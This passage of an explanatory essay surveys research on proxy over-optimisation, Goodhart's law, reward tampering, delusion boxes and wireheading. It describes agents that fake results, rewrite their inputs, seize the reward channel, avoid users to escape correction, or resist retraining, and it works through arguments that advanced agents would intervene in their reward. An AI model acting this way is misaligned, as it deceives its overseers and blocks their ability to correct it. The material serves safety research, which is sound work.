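| Best possible | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

The score rises at every stage from 20 to 100, so it doesn't show that true reward has peaked at 13.4. At that point, adding another unit to a raises true reward by about 0.06, but taking that unit from b lowers it by about 0.11. True reward then falls faster, because each unit of b matters more as b gets scarcer.

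The system still finishes above its starting true reward of 8.9, but that depends on where it starts. With 40 units in each, true reward would start at 12.6, and the same final state would leave the designers clearly worse off than doing nothing.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version in which the losses can be unlimited. A state s is a list of L attributes, such as a and b, and the true reward U(s) rises with each of them. A state is possible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C now stands for the use of shared resources and also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The score includes fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it includes. The system raises its score until it reaches or approaches the highest possible value.

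Their first theorem is that if the state settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free resources for a measured attribute, so the score could still rise.

The main theorem concerns how far true reward can fall. Suppose that, for every level of true reward u, the set of possible states at least that good is *compact*, which here means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Then for any incomplete score, any u and any omitted attribute, true reward eventually falls to u or below if the floor on that attribute is low enough. If the sets are not all compact, this is not guaranteed.

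The proof uses the same trade as the first theorem. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest score in the set. From that state, the system can lower an omitted attribute to raise a measured one, which gives a higher score than any acceptable state has. A system that keeps improving its score must therefore leave the acceptable set.

In the square-root example, b can't go below zero, so true reward never falls below 10. The loss can be unlimited if b can become negative, like a debt. Suppose true reward is −2^(−a/10) − 2^(−b/10). An even split of 50 each gives −0.06. If b can fall no lower than −50, the system ends with 150 of a and a true reward of −32. If the limit is −100, true reward ends at −1,024.

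Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommender system scored on advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not on content diversity or community well-being. True reward is the sum of all four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The score is highest when each measured attribute is 7.1 and the other two are zero. True reward is then 14.1, compared with 20 when all four are equal. As with the square roots, the loss is limited, and the system ends up worse than it started only if its true reward began above 14.1.

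### Testing the premises

The most important assumption is that every attribute uses shared resources, so lowering anything the score omits always frees resources for something it includes. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the paper's result depends heavily on these strict-increase assumptions without much discussion of them. The objection is fair, because a system optimising advertising revenue would gain nothing by reducing community well-being if that well-being took nothing away from revenue.

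Compactness usually requires diminishing returns. If true reward were a + b, moving a unit from b to a would leave it unchanged, and the final state would be as good as any other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition based on each attribute's *sensitivity*, the true reward it adds per unit of resources. As an attribute grows, its sensitivity must never rise and must tend towards zero. Each attribute must also contribute separately to true reward and to resource use, and an extra unit of it must always use at least some minimum amount of resources.

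The theorem covers scores that omit an attribute, but not scores that give it the wrong weight. Suppose the score in the square-root system includes b but gives a twice the weight it should, making it 2√a + √b. The system then stops at a = 80 and b = 20, where true reward is 13.4. This is 0.7 less than in the best state, whereas leaving b out loses 4.1. A score that includes every attribute with inaccurate weights can therefore be much safer than one that measures half of them exactly and omits the rest.

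The remaining premises are endless optimisation, a fixed score and a low enough floor on whatever the score leaves out. Few real systems meet the first two exactly, since training runs end and designers revise their scores. It is harder to rely on a floor to limit the loss, because its level may be unknown. A recommender's diversity is at its lowest when every item is the same, but nobody knows how far a society's trust could fall.

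### Holding the rest still, or changing the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies each relax one of these premises. One remedy is to make the system keep every omitted attribute at its current level. With b held at 20, the square-root system raises a to 80 and stops, so every gain in score is also a gain in true reward. But a system can hold b constant only if it can detect changes in b, and b may be missing from the score because nobody could measure it. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that keeping attributes constant can be harmful. If a tree is growing and its height isn't in the score, the system would have to keep cutting it back.

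The other remedy is to let people change the score or switch the system off at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because a wasteful system could destroy most of b for a tiny rise in a before anyone reacted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces an omitted attribute only to make room for measured ones. They prove that if the score contains the currently most sensitive attributes, small enough improvements in score also improve true reward. In the square-root example, the designers would switch the score from a to b when a is 80 and b is 20, and the system would then move both towards 50.

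Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the score always includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others constant, the state converges to the best possible one. The reviewer who raised the growing tree objected that finding the most sensitive attributes requires the true reward function, which designers could then use as the score. That slightly overstates the difficulty, since knowing what matters most at the moment is easier than writing down a complete function. But designers still can't use the method on attributes that nobody has thought of.

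### Forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control purposes. This became known as *Goodhart's law*. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways it can happen, which Thomas and Uminsky (2020) summarise in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone, an example from Demski and Garrabrant, could run into all of them:

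- *Regressional*: height is only partly related to ability, so the tallest applicant is usually not the best player.
- *Extremal*: the relation changes at the extremes. The very tallest applicants may have a growth disorder that makes it hard to play.
- *Causal*: changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Thicker soles would make the players taller but no better.
- *Adversarial*: applicants who know the rule exaggerate their height. Tampering by an AI system is of this kind.

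The square-root example is closest to the extremal form, since a and true reward rise together until the idle resources run out.

Regressional error alone is fairly harmless when it is normally distributed. Suppose the score is M = G + ξ, where the true value G and the error ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. The expected true value is then half the score. High scores overstate the true value on average, but higher scores still go with higher true values, so choosing the highest score remains sensible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse this model and find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when errors are normal. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge true values, the effect is strong, and among the top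 scores, higher ones go with lower true values.

Suppose the quality of a program's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and a scorer reports it exactly, except that a flaw adds between 100 and 1,000 points to the score of one answer in 10,000. The highest-scoring of ten answers is on average about 1.5 points better than the mean. With 1,000 answers, there is a 10% chance that one with an inflated score wins, but the winner's quality still averages about 2.9 points above the mean. With 100,000 answers, one with an inflated score is almost certain to win, and its quality is on average no better than the mean.

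Developers often limit such effects by penalising *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a trained model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Suppose that once in a trillion times, the original model produces an answer that the score overrates by a million points. If training raises that rate to once in a thousand, the average score rises by 1,000 points while the average true reward barely changes. The divergence is only about 0.02, because 99.9% of the answers are as before.

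A penalty can restrain the exploitation of light-tailed errors. If the chance of an error falls exponentially with its size, the divergence needed to exploit large errors grows roughly in proportion to the score gained. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true reward. When they searched for extreme scores in existing reward models (networks trained to predict people's preferences), the results were consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may not have light tails. Light tails also don't protect against an omission, since true reward falls even with the square-root score, which contains no random error.

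### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured how true reward changes as a language model optimises an imperfect score. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in their place. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, optimised answers against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell.

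Part of the decline may be causal. Gao and colleagues suggest that if informative answers tend to be longer, a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces long answers that are no more informative. They did not expect their models to be capable of the adversarial form, in which a model actively manipulates the proxy, and they advised caution in extrapolating the curves to systems that are capable of it.

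They also found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of answers is relevant to any given prompt. A policy that uses M comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most K can improve on the original model by no more than

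σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so on average the policy can't do better than the best of those 2pM. The best of m normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. With p = 1 and σ = 1, the limit is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%.

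Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in data justifies about 2.3 more units of divergence. They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The gains grew roughly with the square root of log M, which explained 97–99% of their variation, with or without noise in the preferences.

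This is good evidence about errors caused by too little data, but neither experiment tests a measure that leaves something out. The gold model's preferences are the true reward by definition, so the comparisons reflect everything that counts. If human raters can't see b, their comparisons contain information only about a, and a larger budget based on a larger data set would take the system further towards 100 and 0.

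### Why proxies often work

Most organisations use incomplete measures, and many get good results from them. The square-root example suggests one reason. The first 60 units of a came from idle resources, and they raised true reward by half without affecting b. A badly run system can improve on almost any sensible measure before it has to sacrifice anything.

Omitted attributes may also be necessary for the measured ones. Suppose each unit of b can support at most four units of a, as maintenance supports production. The score is then highest at 80 units of a and 20 of b, and the system protects b without being told to. If each unit of b supports only one unit of a, the score is highest at 50 units of each, which is the best state. A statistical correlation doesn't give the same protection. Health costs were highly correlated with illness, but the software still underestimated the needs of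 Black patients.

A score that is almost right can also lead a system away from its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that must pass through a useful intermediate state to reach its goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the system can then gain nothing more for about 1,000 steps, so it averages about 0.1 points per step. If the score's only error is to give 5 points, or 5% of the largest reward, for each step in the intermediate state, the system scores best by staying there forever and never reaches the goal.

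Limiting optimisation can stop a system before the damage starts, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose it. Knowing where to stop is difficult because the score keeps rising. Occasional checks on b can show when to stop, even if b is far too expensive to use for training. If the designers check b each time a gains 10 units, they will notice the fall from 13.4 to 12.6 at the first check after the peak and can go back.

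Revising the score regularly can do better still. If the designers change the score from a to b when b gets scarce, and back to a when a gets scarce, both stay close to 50. Even if the system overshoots by 10 units each time, true reward at 40 and 60 is only 0.07 below the best.

Both methods depend on learning about b in time. User ratings of a chatbot's advice, for instance, arrive long before anyone knows whether the advice was good. Suppose a starts at 80 and b at 20, a rises by 10 units a month, and readings of b arrive three months late. Then b reaches zero after two months, and the designers see the first sign of its fall two months later.

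## Goals about sensor readings and goals about the world

Even if every high score during training went with a good result, a system trained on that score could end up with the goal of bringing about the result or the goal of receiving the score. Both goals produce the same behaviour until the system finds a way to get the score without the result.

### An apricot on a plate

A *goal over observations* ranks outcomes by what reaches the system through its sensors and feedback channels. A *goal over states* ranks them by what happens in the world. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, write the designers' preferences as a function of the sequence of states, u(s₁, s₂, ...). The agent's goal is a function of its actions and percepts, ũ(a₁, e₁, a₂, e₂, ...), where a percept is everything the agent receives in one step, usually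 including a reward.

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an online article on AI alignment, describes an agent whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. An agent with enough options could get the reward without the apricot by making a fake that fools the person, taking control of the button, changing what it experiences when someone presses the button, or taking over the reward channel itself.

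Suppose a real apricot takes 3 units of effort, a wax one takes 1, and either leads to a button press. An agent whose goal is to observe the button press, which it values at 10, gets 7 from the real apricot and 9 from the wax one. An agent whose goal is a real apricot, which it also values at 10, gets 7 from the real one and −1 from the wax one. The two agents may have the same beliefs about wax, but the first uses them to predict the button press and the second uses them to predict what will be on the plate.

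An agent with a goal about the state of the world can still make honest mistakes, and it will serve wax fruit if it mistakes it for real fruit. But it has a reason to cut the fruit open and check, while an agent that only needs the person to press the button has that reason only if the person might check too.

Arbital proposes a toy problem for studying this and describes it as untested. In early training, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that only producing real apricots earns reward. They then allow more actions, including easier ways to get reward. Arbital predicts that agents trained by current methods would switch to the easier ways. A solution would have to keep the agent producing apricots and let it use its new options to produce them more effectively, so simply ending its training would not qualify.

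One approach is to add a second signal that marks each fake way of getting reward, later remove that signal, and see whether the agent also avoids new fakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, comments in the article that this is easier to try than teaching the agent which hidden cause of the reward matters. However, the agent might learn only not to interfere with the signal itself. If someone else began tampering with the button, Yudkowsky would trust the agent more if it had identified apricots as the cause of the reward.

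### A reward is only as good as its environment

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that rewarding an agent based on observations is a problem even if the agent never tampers with the reward channel. A reward function could rate each camera image as a wise and moral person would after long thought, but it would still have to give a completely black image the same rating whether it came from a peaceful night or a disaster in the dark. Many states of the world can produce the same image, so no single rating can be right for all of them. Designers can therefore judge the reward function only by the behaviour it leads to, which depends on what the agent is able to do.

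One example from the discussion of Turner's argument is an agent that is supposed to gather the blue blocks in a room but is rewarded for seeing blue. If it can only carry blocks, its best policy may well be to gather them in front of its camera, where they might fill 20% of the picture. If it also has a brush and blue paint, it can fill 100% of the picture by painting the wall.

The argument applies to a capable, farsighted agent that sees only part of the world and whose reward depends only on its present observation. Turner listed several exceptions. If the agent sees the whole state, some reward function has only desirable optimal policies, at least in deterministic environments with finitely many states. Basing the reward on the last few observations together doesn't solve the problem, but using very long histories or much richer observations might. The argument also doesn't cover training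 methods that score whole trajectories, or that update the policy using something other than a reward for each moment.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) show in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that if some deterministic policy reliably does a task, a reward on the full history of actions and observations can encourage the task without encouraging tampering. The agent receives reward for as long as its actions match that policy. As they acknowledge, this is little use in practice, because anyone who could write such a reward could program the policy directly. A useful reward has to be given for completing the task by any method.

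A reward on observations is adequate only if the intended behaviour is the agent's easiest way to produce the rewarded observations and the designers can establish this beforehand. Both conditions can realistically be met for a robot arm in a cage without paint. Turner's conclusion holds where the agent has too many options for anyone to check.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what different agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. They imagined a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. With each action, the agent also supplies a short program, and the box applies it to the next observation before the agent receives it. The agents are idealised learners with unlimited computing power, and they have explored enough to think that the box probably exists. They differ mainly in what they maximise:

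| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early arrival of observations that count as reaching a goal | Yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
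| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments its observations rule out | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ its average reward in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

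P > 1 ÷ (2 − r̄).

An agent that gets a reward of 0.5 without the box needs to be 67% sure that the box exists before trying to use it. If the reward is 0.9, the agent needs to be 91% sure. Giving an agent a high reward for honest work delays its use of the box but doesn't prevent it.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If it can display the goal in three steps but needs ten to achieve it, the box is the better choice when P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128.

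The box is much less useful to the knowledge-seeking agent. The agent can learn little from a program it wrote itself except that the box exists, whereas real observations can rule out many more environments. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as arguments rather than theorems.

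Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the exception holds only if the box's programs cannot generate truly random observations, which would be as unpredictable as the world. The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is also very specialised. It would put an apricot on a plate only to learn something, so its immunity is of limited use to designers who simply want the apricot on the plate.

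An agent that uses the delusion box need not become passive. A reinforcement-learning agent can use it to replace only its reward, so it still observes the world accurately. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. Its reward is already at the maximum, so a change to its code could only lower it.

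### Treating the signal as evidence

Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent in *Learning What to Value* (2011). A *value learner* doesn't maximise a signal. It has a set of possible utility functions and a rule, P(U | h), for how probable each one is after a history h of actions and observations. It chooses the actions that maximise

Σₕ P(h) Σᵤ P(U | h) U(h),

where P(h) is the probability of each history given those actions. A message from the designers is then evidence about which utility function is right.

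How well this works depends on the rule for inferring the designers' wishes from the agent's records. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that its designers want apricots or peaches. It can always supply peaches, but finds an apricot only one time in five. Supplying peaches is worth 0.5. If the rule makes peaches 95% probable whenever the records contain a request for them, forging a request raises the value to 0.95. If the rule gives no weight to requests that the agent wrote itself, the agent gains nothing by forging one.

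Everitt and colleagues analyse a closely related method called *direct learning*. The agent tries to maximise the reward function its designers intend, and uses data they provide to learn what it is. On certain assumptions about the data, they show that the agent can have no reason to influence the data except to make them more informative. Even this can cause harm, since an agent might interrogate people forcefully to learn their preferences. The method is also very sensitive to the rule that links the data to the intended reward. The designers have to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn the rule from experience.

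### Judging plans with a model

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines the agent's goal in terms of its learned model of the environment. Suppose the model contains a variable for whether an apricot is on the plate. If the agent considers taping a photograph of an apricot over its camera, the model predicts that the camera will show an apricot but the plate will be empty. The utility function depends on the plate variable, so the plan earns no utility. A delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own observations, would only deprive this agent of information.

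Hibbard accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to use it. This is a fair answer for errors that make the agent's predictions wrong, but not for errors like the undetected leak in tank 1, which left every prediction correct.

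The reward function is also a program on a computer, and an agent may be able to alter it. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish *reward function tampering*, which changes the program that computes the reward, from tampering with the program's inputs. Their remedy for reward function tampering goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary agent at time k plans to maximise Σ R(sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the reward function it will have at a later time t. Under the remedy, the agent instead maximises Σ R(sₜ; Θₖ), so it judges every future state by the reward function it has at time k. The higher rewards that a more generous function would give then don't count in favour of installing it.

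They illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects this error, and stepping on special tiles switches the value of rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary agent sets both values to 1 and collects everything.

An agent with the modified objective acts differently depending on whether it accounts for *time-inconsistency*, meaning that a change to its reward function would change its later actions. If it does, it avoids the user and the tiles to protect its present reward function, and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its present reward function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds. However, it also has no reason to protect a correct reward function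 from accidental changes.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions, and that it scores states of the world rather than future reward functions. If people could read the agent's reward function, for instance, the agent might change it to look more cooperative.

An agent that judges plans by its present reward function can still fool that function. If the function counts the diamonds in a camera image, it will count pictures of diamonds taped to the lens as real ones, even though the agent hasn't altered it. Everitt and colleagues address this by adopting Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the agent's belief state. Designers then have to know which part of the belief state represents diamonds.

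### Finding the quantity inside a learned model

John Wentworth's 2020 essay "The Pointers Problem" describes a difficulty in giving machines goals about the world. People care about things like a friend's happiness or the health of a forest, which are variables in their own models of the world that they don't observe directly. To give a machine such a goal, someone has to find the corresponding variable in the machine's model, and there may not be one.

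Accurate predictions don't solve the problem, as the two tanks from the section on observability can show. At each step half of tank 1 flows into tank 2, which has the only sensor. One program might model the two levels, x₁ and x₂. Another might model the total, T = x₁ + x₂, together with x₂, using the rules

T′ = T and x₂′ = 0.5T + 0.5x₂.

The two programs always predict the same readings. Suppose each tank starts with 4 units, and the designers tell each program to keep the first variable in its model above 3. The program that models x₁ has to add water after one step, when tank 1 has fallen to 2. The program that models T does nothing, because the total stays at 8 while tank 1 drains.

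With two variables, it is easy to work out that x₁ is T − x₂, but nobody has a translation like this for the whole of a large neural network. The world-model theorems described earlier show that some capable agents' policies contain the probabilities of moving between states, but not that the agents represent states in terms people would recognise. Getting a system to report what its model contains is a separate research problem.

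Turner doubted that specifying a concept inside a model would be much easier than specifying the right reward. He knew of no fundamental progress towards a machine that would maximise the amount of diamond in the physical world. Another participant in the discussion was more hopeful, because neural networks already learn some human concepts without being trained to. For example, OpenAI had found a single unit that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict the text of product reviews.

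The same participant accepted that a concept with slightly wrong boundaries could fail badly under optimisation. For example, when a program alters an image to make an ordinary classifier increasingly certain that it shows a dog, the result may look grotesque to people. The participant recalled a more robust classifier for which similar changes produced images that also looked right to people. They suggested tracking the classifier's uncertainty so that the agent could avoid doubtful cases.

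The hopeful view holds only if a learned concept stays accurate in the situations an agent creates by optimising for it, which may look nothing like the training data. Turner's doubt is justified if the concept also covers something other than diamond that the agent can produce more easily.

### Keeping the goal when the model changes

Even a correct link between an agent's goal and its model may not last. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and objects its model contains. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, a goal defined in the old ontology may no longer have a clear meaning.

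Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. Its model represents this belief as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. A reward function that reads the first number now favours state 2, though nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to resist retraining to preserve its old model. An agent that ignores the effect won't resist, but it may then pursue the reversed goal.

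De Blanc's approach is to translate the goal. For each new state s′, the agent finds probabilities ψ(s | s′) that link it to the old states s, choosing them so that the two models behave as similarly as possible under the same actions. It then carries the old utilities across:

U′(s′) = Σₛ ψ(s | s′) U(s).

Suppose an old model divided apricots into ripe, with utility 1, and rotten, with utility 0, while the new one also includes fermenting apricots. If a fermenting apricot's best match is 70% ripe and 30% rotten, its utility is 0.7. But the designers may consider fermenting fruit worthless, or prefer it for making brandy. The match depends on how the states behave, which may have little to do with why people value them. Translating the old utilities this way is enough if everything people care about affects the behaviour being matched. Otherwise someone has to decide what utility the new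 states have, which people may never have considered.

### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent which learns its goal from reward would probably intervene in the process that delivers that reward. Researchers often call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

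The argument concerns an agent that plans over a long period in an environment it doesn't fully know. In the apricot example, the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On the *distal* hypothesis, reward depends on whether an apricot is on the plate. On the *proximal* hypothesis, it depends on the signal that arrives through the reward channel. The argument makes six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
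2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts rationally on them.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a wide enough range of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

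The first and third assumptions imply that the agent takes both hypotheses seriously. As long as nobody interferes with the button, all the agent's data fit both. The second and fourth assumptions give it a reason to run a test, such as causing a button press while the plate is empty. If the reward arrives, the distal hypothesis is wrong. No observation can refute the proximal hypothesis in the same way, because every reward the agent receives comes through the channel. The fifth assumption implies that the agent can probably gain lasting control of the channel, and the sixth implies that people who try to prevent this will likely lose.

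Whether a test is worthwhile depends heavily on the third and fourth assumptions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by supplying apricots, would earn 1 per step by controlling the channel, and has 10,000 steps left. A test takes ten steps, so the agent loses 5. If the proximal hypothesis is true, control gains the agent an extra 0.5 on each of the remaining 9,990 steps, or 4,995 in total. If the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of only 1%, the expected gain is still about 50, ten times the loss. The test isn't worthwhile if the probability is below about 0.1%. It also isn't worthwhile at 1% if only 100 steps are left, because the expected gain is then 0.45.

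This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss giving the agent a short planning horizon (*myopia*) as one remedy. The others are imitating people, limiting how far the agent departs from ordinary behaviour (*quantilization*), making it averse to risk, and inferring the goal from people's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about all five.

Cohen also describes a case where the third assumption fails. An agent that has only played chess can explain its rewards with a very simple model in which the world is a chessboard, whereas the proximal hypothesis would require it to model a computer and its memory as well. Cohen expects agents that do useful work in the physical world to lack this protection, because they need detailed models of that world anyway.

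The paper also concludes that the consequences could be catastrophic, but one critic couldn't see how this followed from the six assumptions alone. An agent might secure its reward using few resources and leave everyone else alone. Ring and Orseau's comparison with an agent that only preserves itself suggests an answer, since an agent with full reward still benefits from making it less likely to lose that reward. However, the damage then depends on how much the agent values this protection and how much it has to take from people to get it.

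### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

A different objection is that trained agents may not have reward as their goal at all. Turner argued this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, and he has since withdrawn his earlier argument about rewards on observations because it treated reward functions as specifying goals. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, each action changes the network's parameters, θ, by

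Δθ = αR ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave the action, α is the learning rate and R is the reward. The reward affects only the size and direction of the change, much as if it set a different learning rate for each action. The formula doesn't require the network to represent or value reward. If the agent never interferes with the button during training, no update directly strengthens interference. Training could still strengthen it indirectly if the network learns a general strategy of doing whatever gets the button pressed.

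One critic of Cohen's argument compared the agent to a monk who realises that narcotics would feel better than meditation. The monk may still refuse them because he knows they would change what he cares about. On this view, an agent could understand exactly where its reward comes from, as the first assumption requires, and still have no interest in taking control of it.

Cohen replied that some tasks are impossible without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, to do well with 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, an agent must use the early attempts to find out what produces reward and the later ones to produce more of it. An agent that performs well across a wide range of environments must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately, and Cohen expects it to find the same strategy effective elsewhere. The critics answered that an agent might pursue a high score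 for other reasons, as people do when they enjoy a game. Cohen thinks the reason doesn't matter, because his argument depends only on how the agent behaves.

The video games show that a general agent needs to be able to investigate and pursue reward. They are weaker evidence that it would use this ability to tamper with its own reward channel, since succeeding might change the goals it already has.

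The two sides disagree less about whether agents will interfere with the channel. Quintin Pope, one of Cohen's critics, thought an AI would probably try to control the button to prevent changes to its values. Everitt and colleagues' rock-gathering agent avoids the user for the same reason. So the channel may need protection even if Turner is right about reward.

Cohen and colleagues' account of why advanced agents would interfere with their reward is right only if the agents are still working out their goals from reward when they become able to interfere with it, and are as curious about the reward channel as they are about a new game. Turner's account is right only if training gives agents goals about other things before they discover how to interfere, and those goals remain stable as the agents become more capable.

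## Faulty and tampered channels, and what redundancy can repair

An agent can exploit an error in its reward channel without taking control of it. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets over and over. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a boat that won.

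Engineers usually deal with an unreliable instrument by adding others and comparing their readings. Research on rewards and research on sensors have both found that this is enough only when the reliable channels outnumber the faulty ones, and both assume a limit on how many channels can go wrong.

### A state that distorts its own score

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define a *corrupt-reward Markov decision process*. It is an ordinary decision process with a finite number of states and rewards between 0 and 1, plus a corruption function C. In state s the agent receives

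R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)),

where R is the true reward and R̂ is the observed reward. Where the channel works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In the lagoon, C_s turns a true reward of 0 into a high score. The same definition covers a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and an agent that hijacks the channel on purpose.

As with the camera's blind spot, repetition doesn't reveal the error, because the thousandth circuit of the lagoon scores as well as the first. The agent always has accurate information about which state it is in, but not about which states have corrupt rewards.

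### Every world has a mirror image

The first theorem in the paper is a *no-free-lunch theorem*: if any corruption is possible, no agent can do well in every world. To see why, suppose racing scores 0.8 per step and circling scores 1. At least two worlds fit these scores:

| Behaviour | Observed score | True reward if the lagoon is corrupt | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
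| Circling | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the mirror world, the lagoon's score is accurate and the race's score is too high. The general proof pairs every world with a mirror image in the same way:

1. Replace each true reward r with 1 − r, and change the corruption function so that 1 − r now produces the score that r used to produce. Every observed score stays the same, so the agent behaves the same way in both worlds.
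2. For any policy, the total true rewards in the two worlds add up to t after t steps. The best policy in one world is therefore the worst in the other.
3. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can reach in the first world, and let G be the agent's total. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror world the best total is t − m and the agent gets t − G, so its regret is G − m.
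4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is M − m divided by 2 or more.

M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the first world. Choosing the world where this gap is largest shows that no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent. In the boat example, the gap is 0.8 per step. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between racing and circling has a regret of 0.4 per step in both worlds, and no agent can guarantee less.

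The same indistinguishability argument applies to rewards. People find the mirror world absurd because they know that the point of a race is to win it, but the agent can't learn that from its score. Designers therefore have to assume something about how the channel can fail.

### Two corrupt states are enough

Everitt and colleagues next make the agent's task much easier. They assume that the designers can guarantee accurate rewards in certain safe states, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there. High true rewards are also common, in that for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. They set no limit on the size of an error, because the errors in the lagoon and the shower are about as large as they could be.

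The paper then compares an agent that maximises its observed reward with one that maximises its expected true reward and treats the scores only as evidence. In the worst case, both do almost as badly as possible, even though the second is like the value learner described in the last section and might be expected to cope better.

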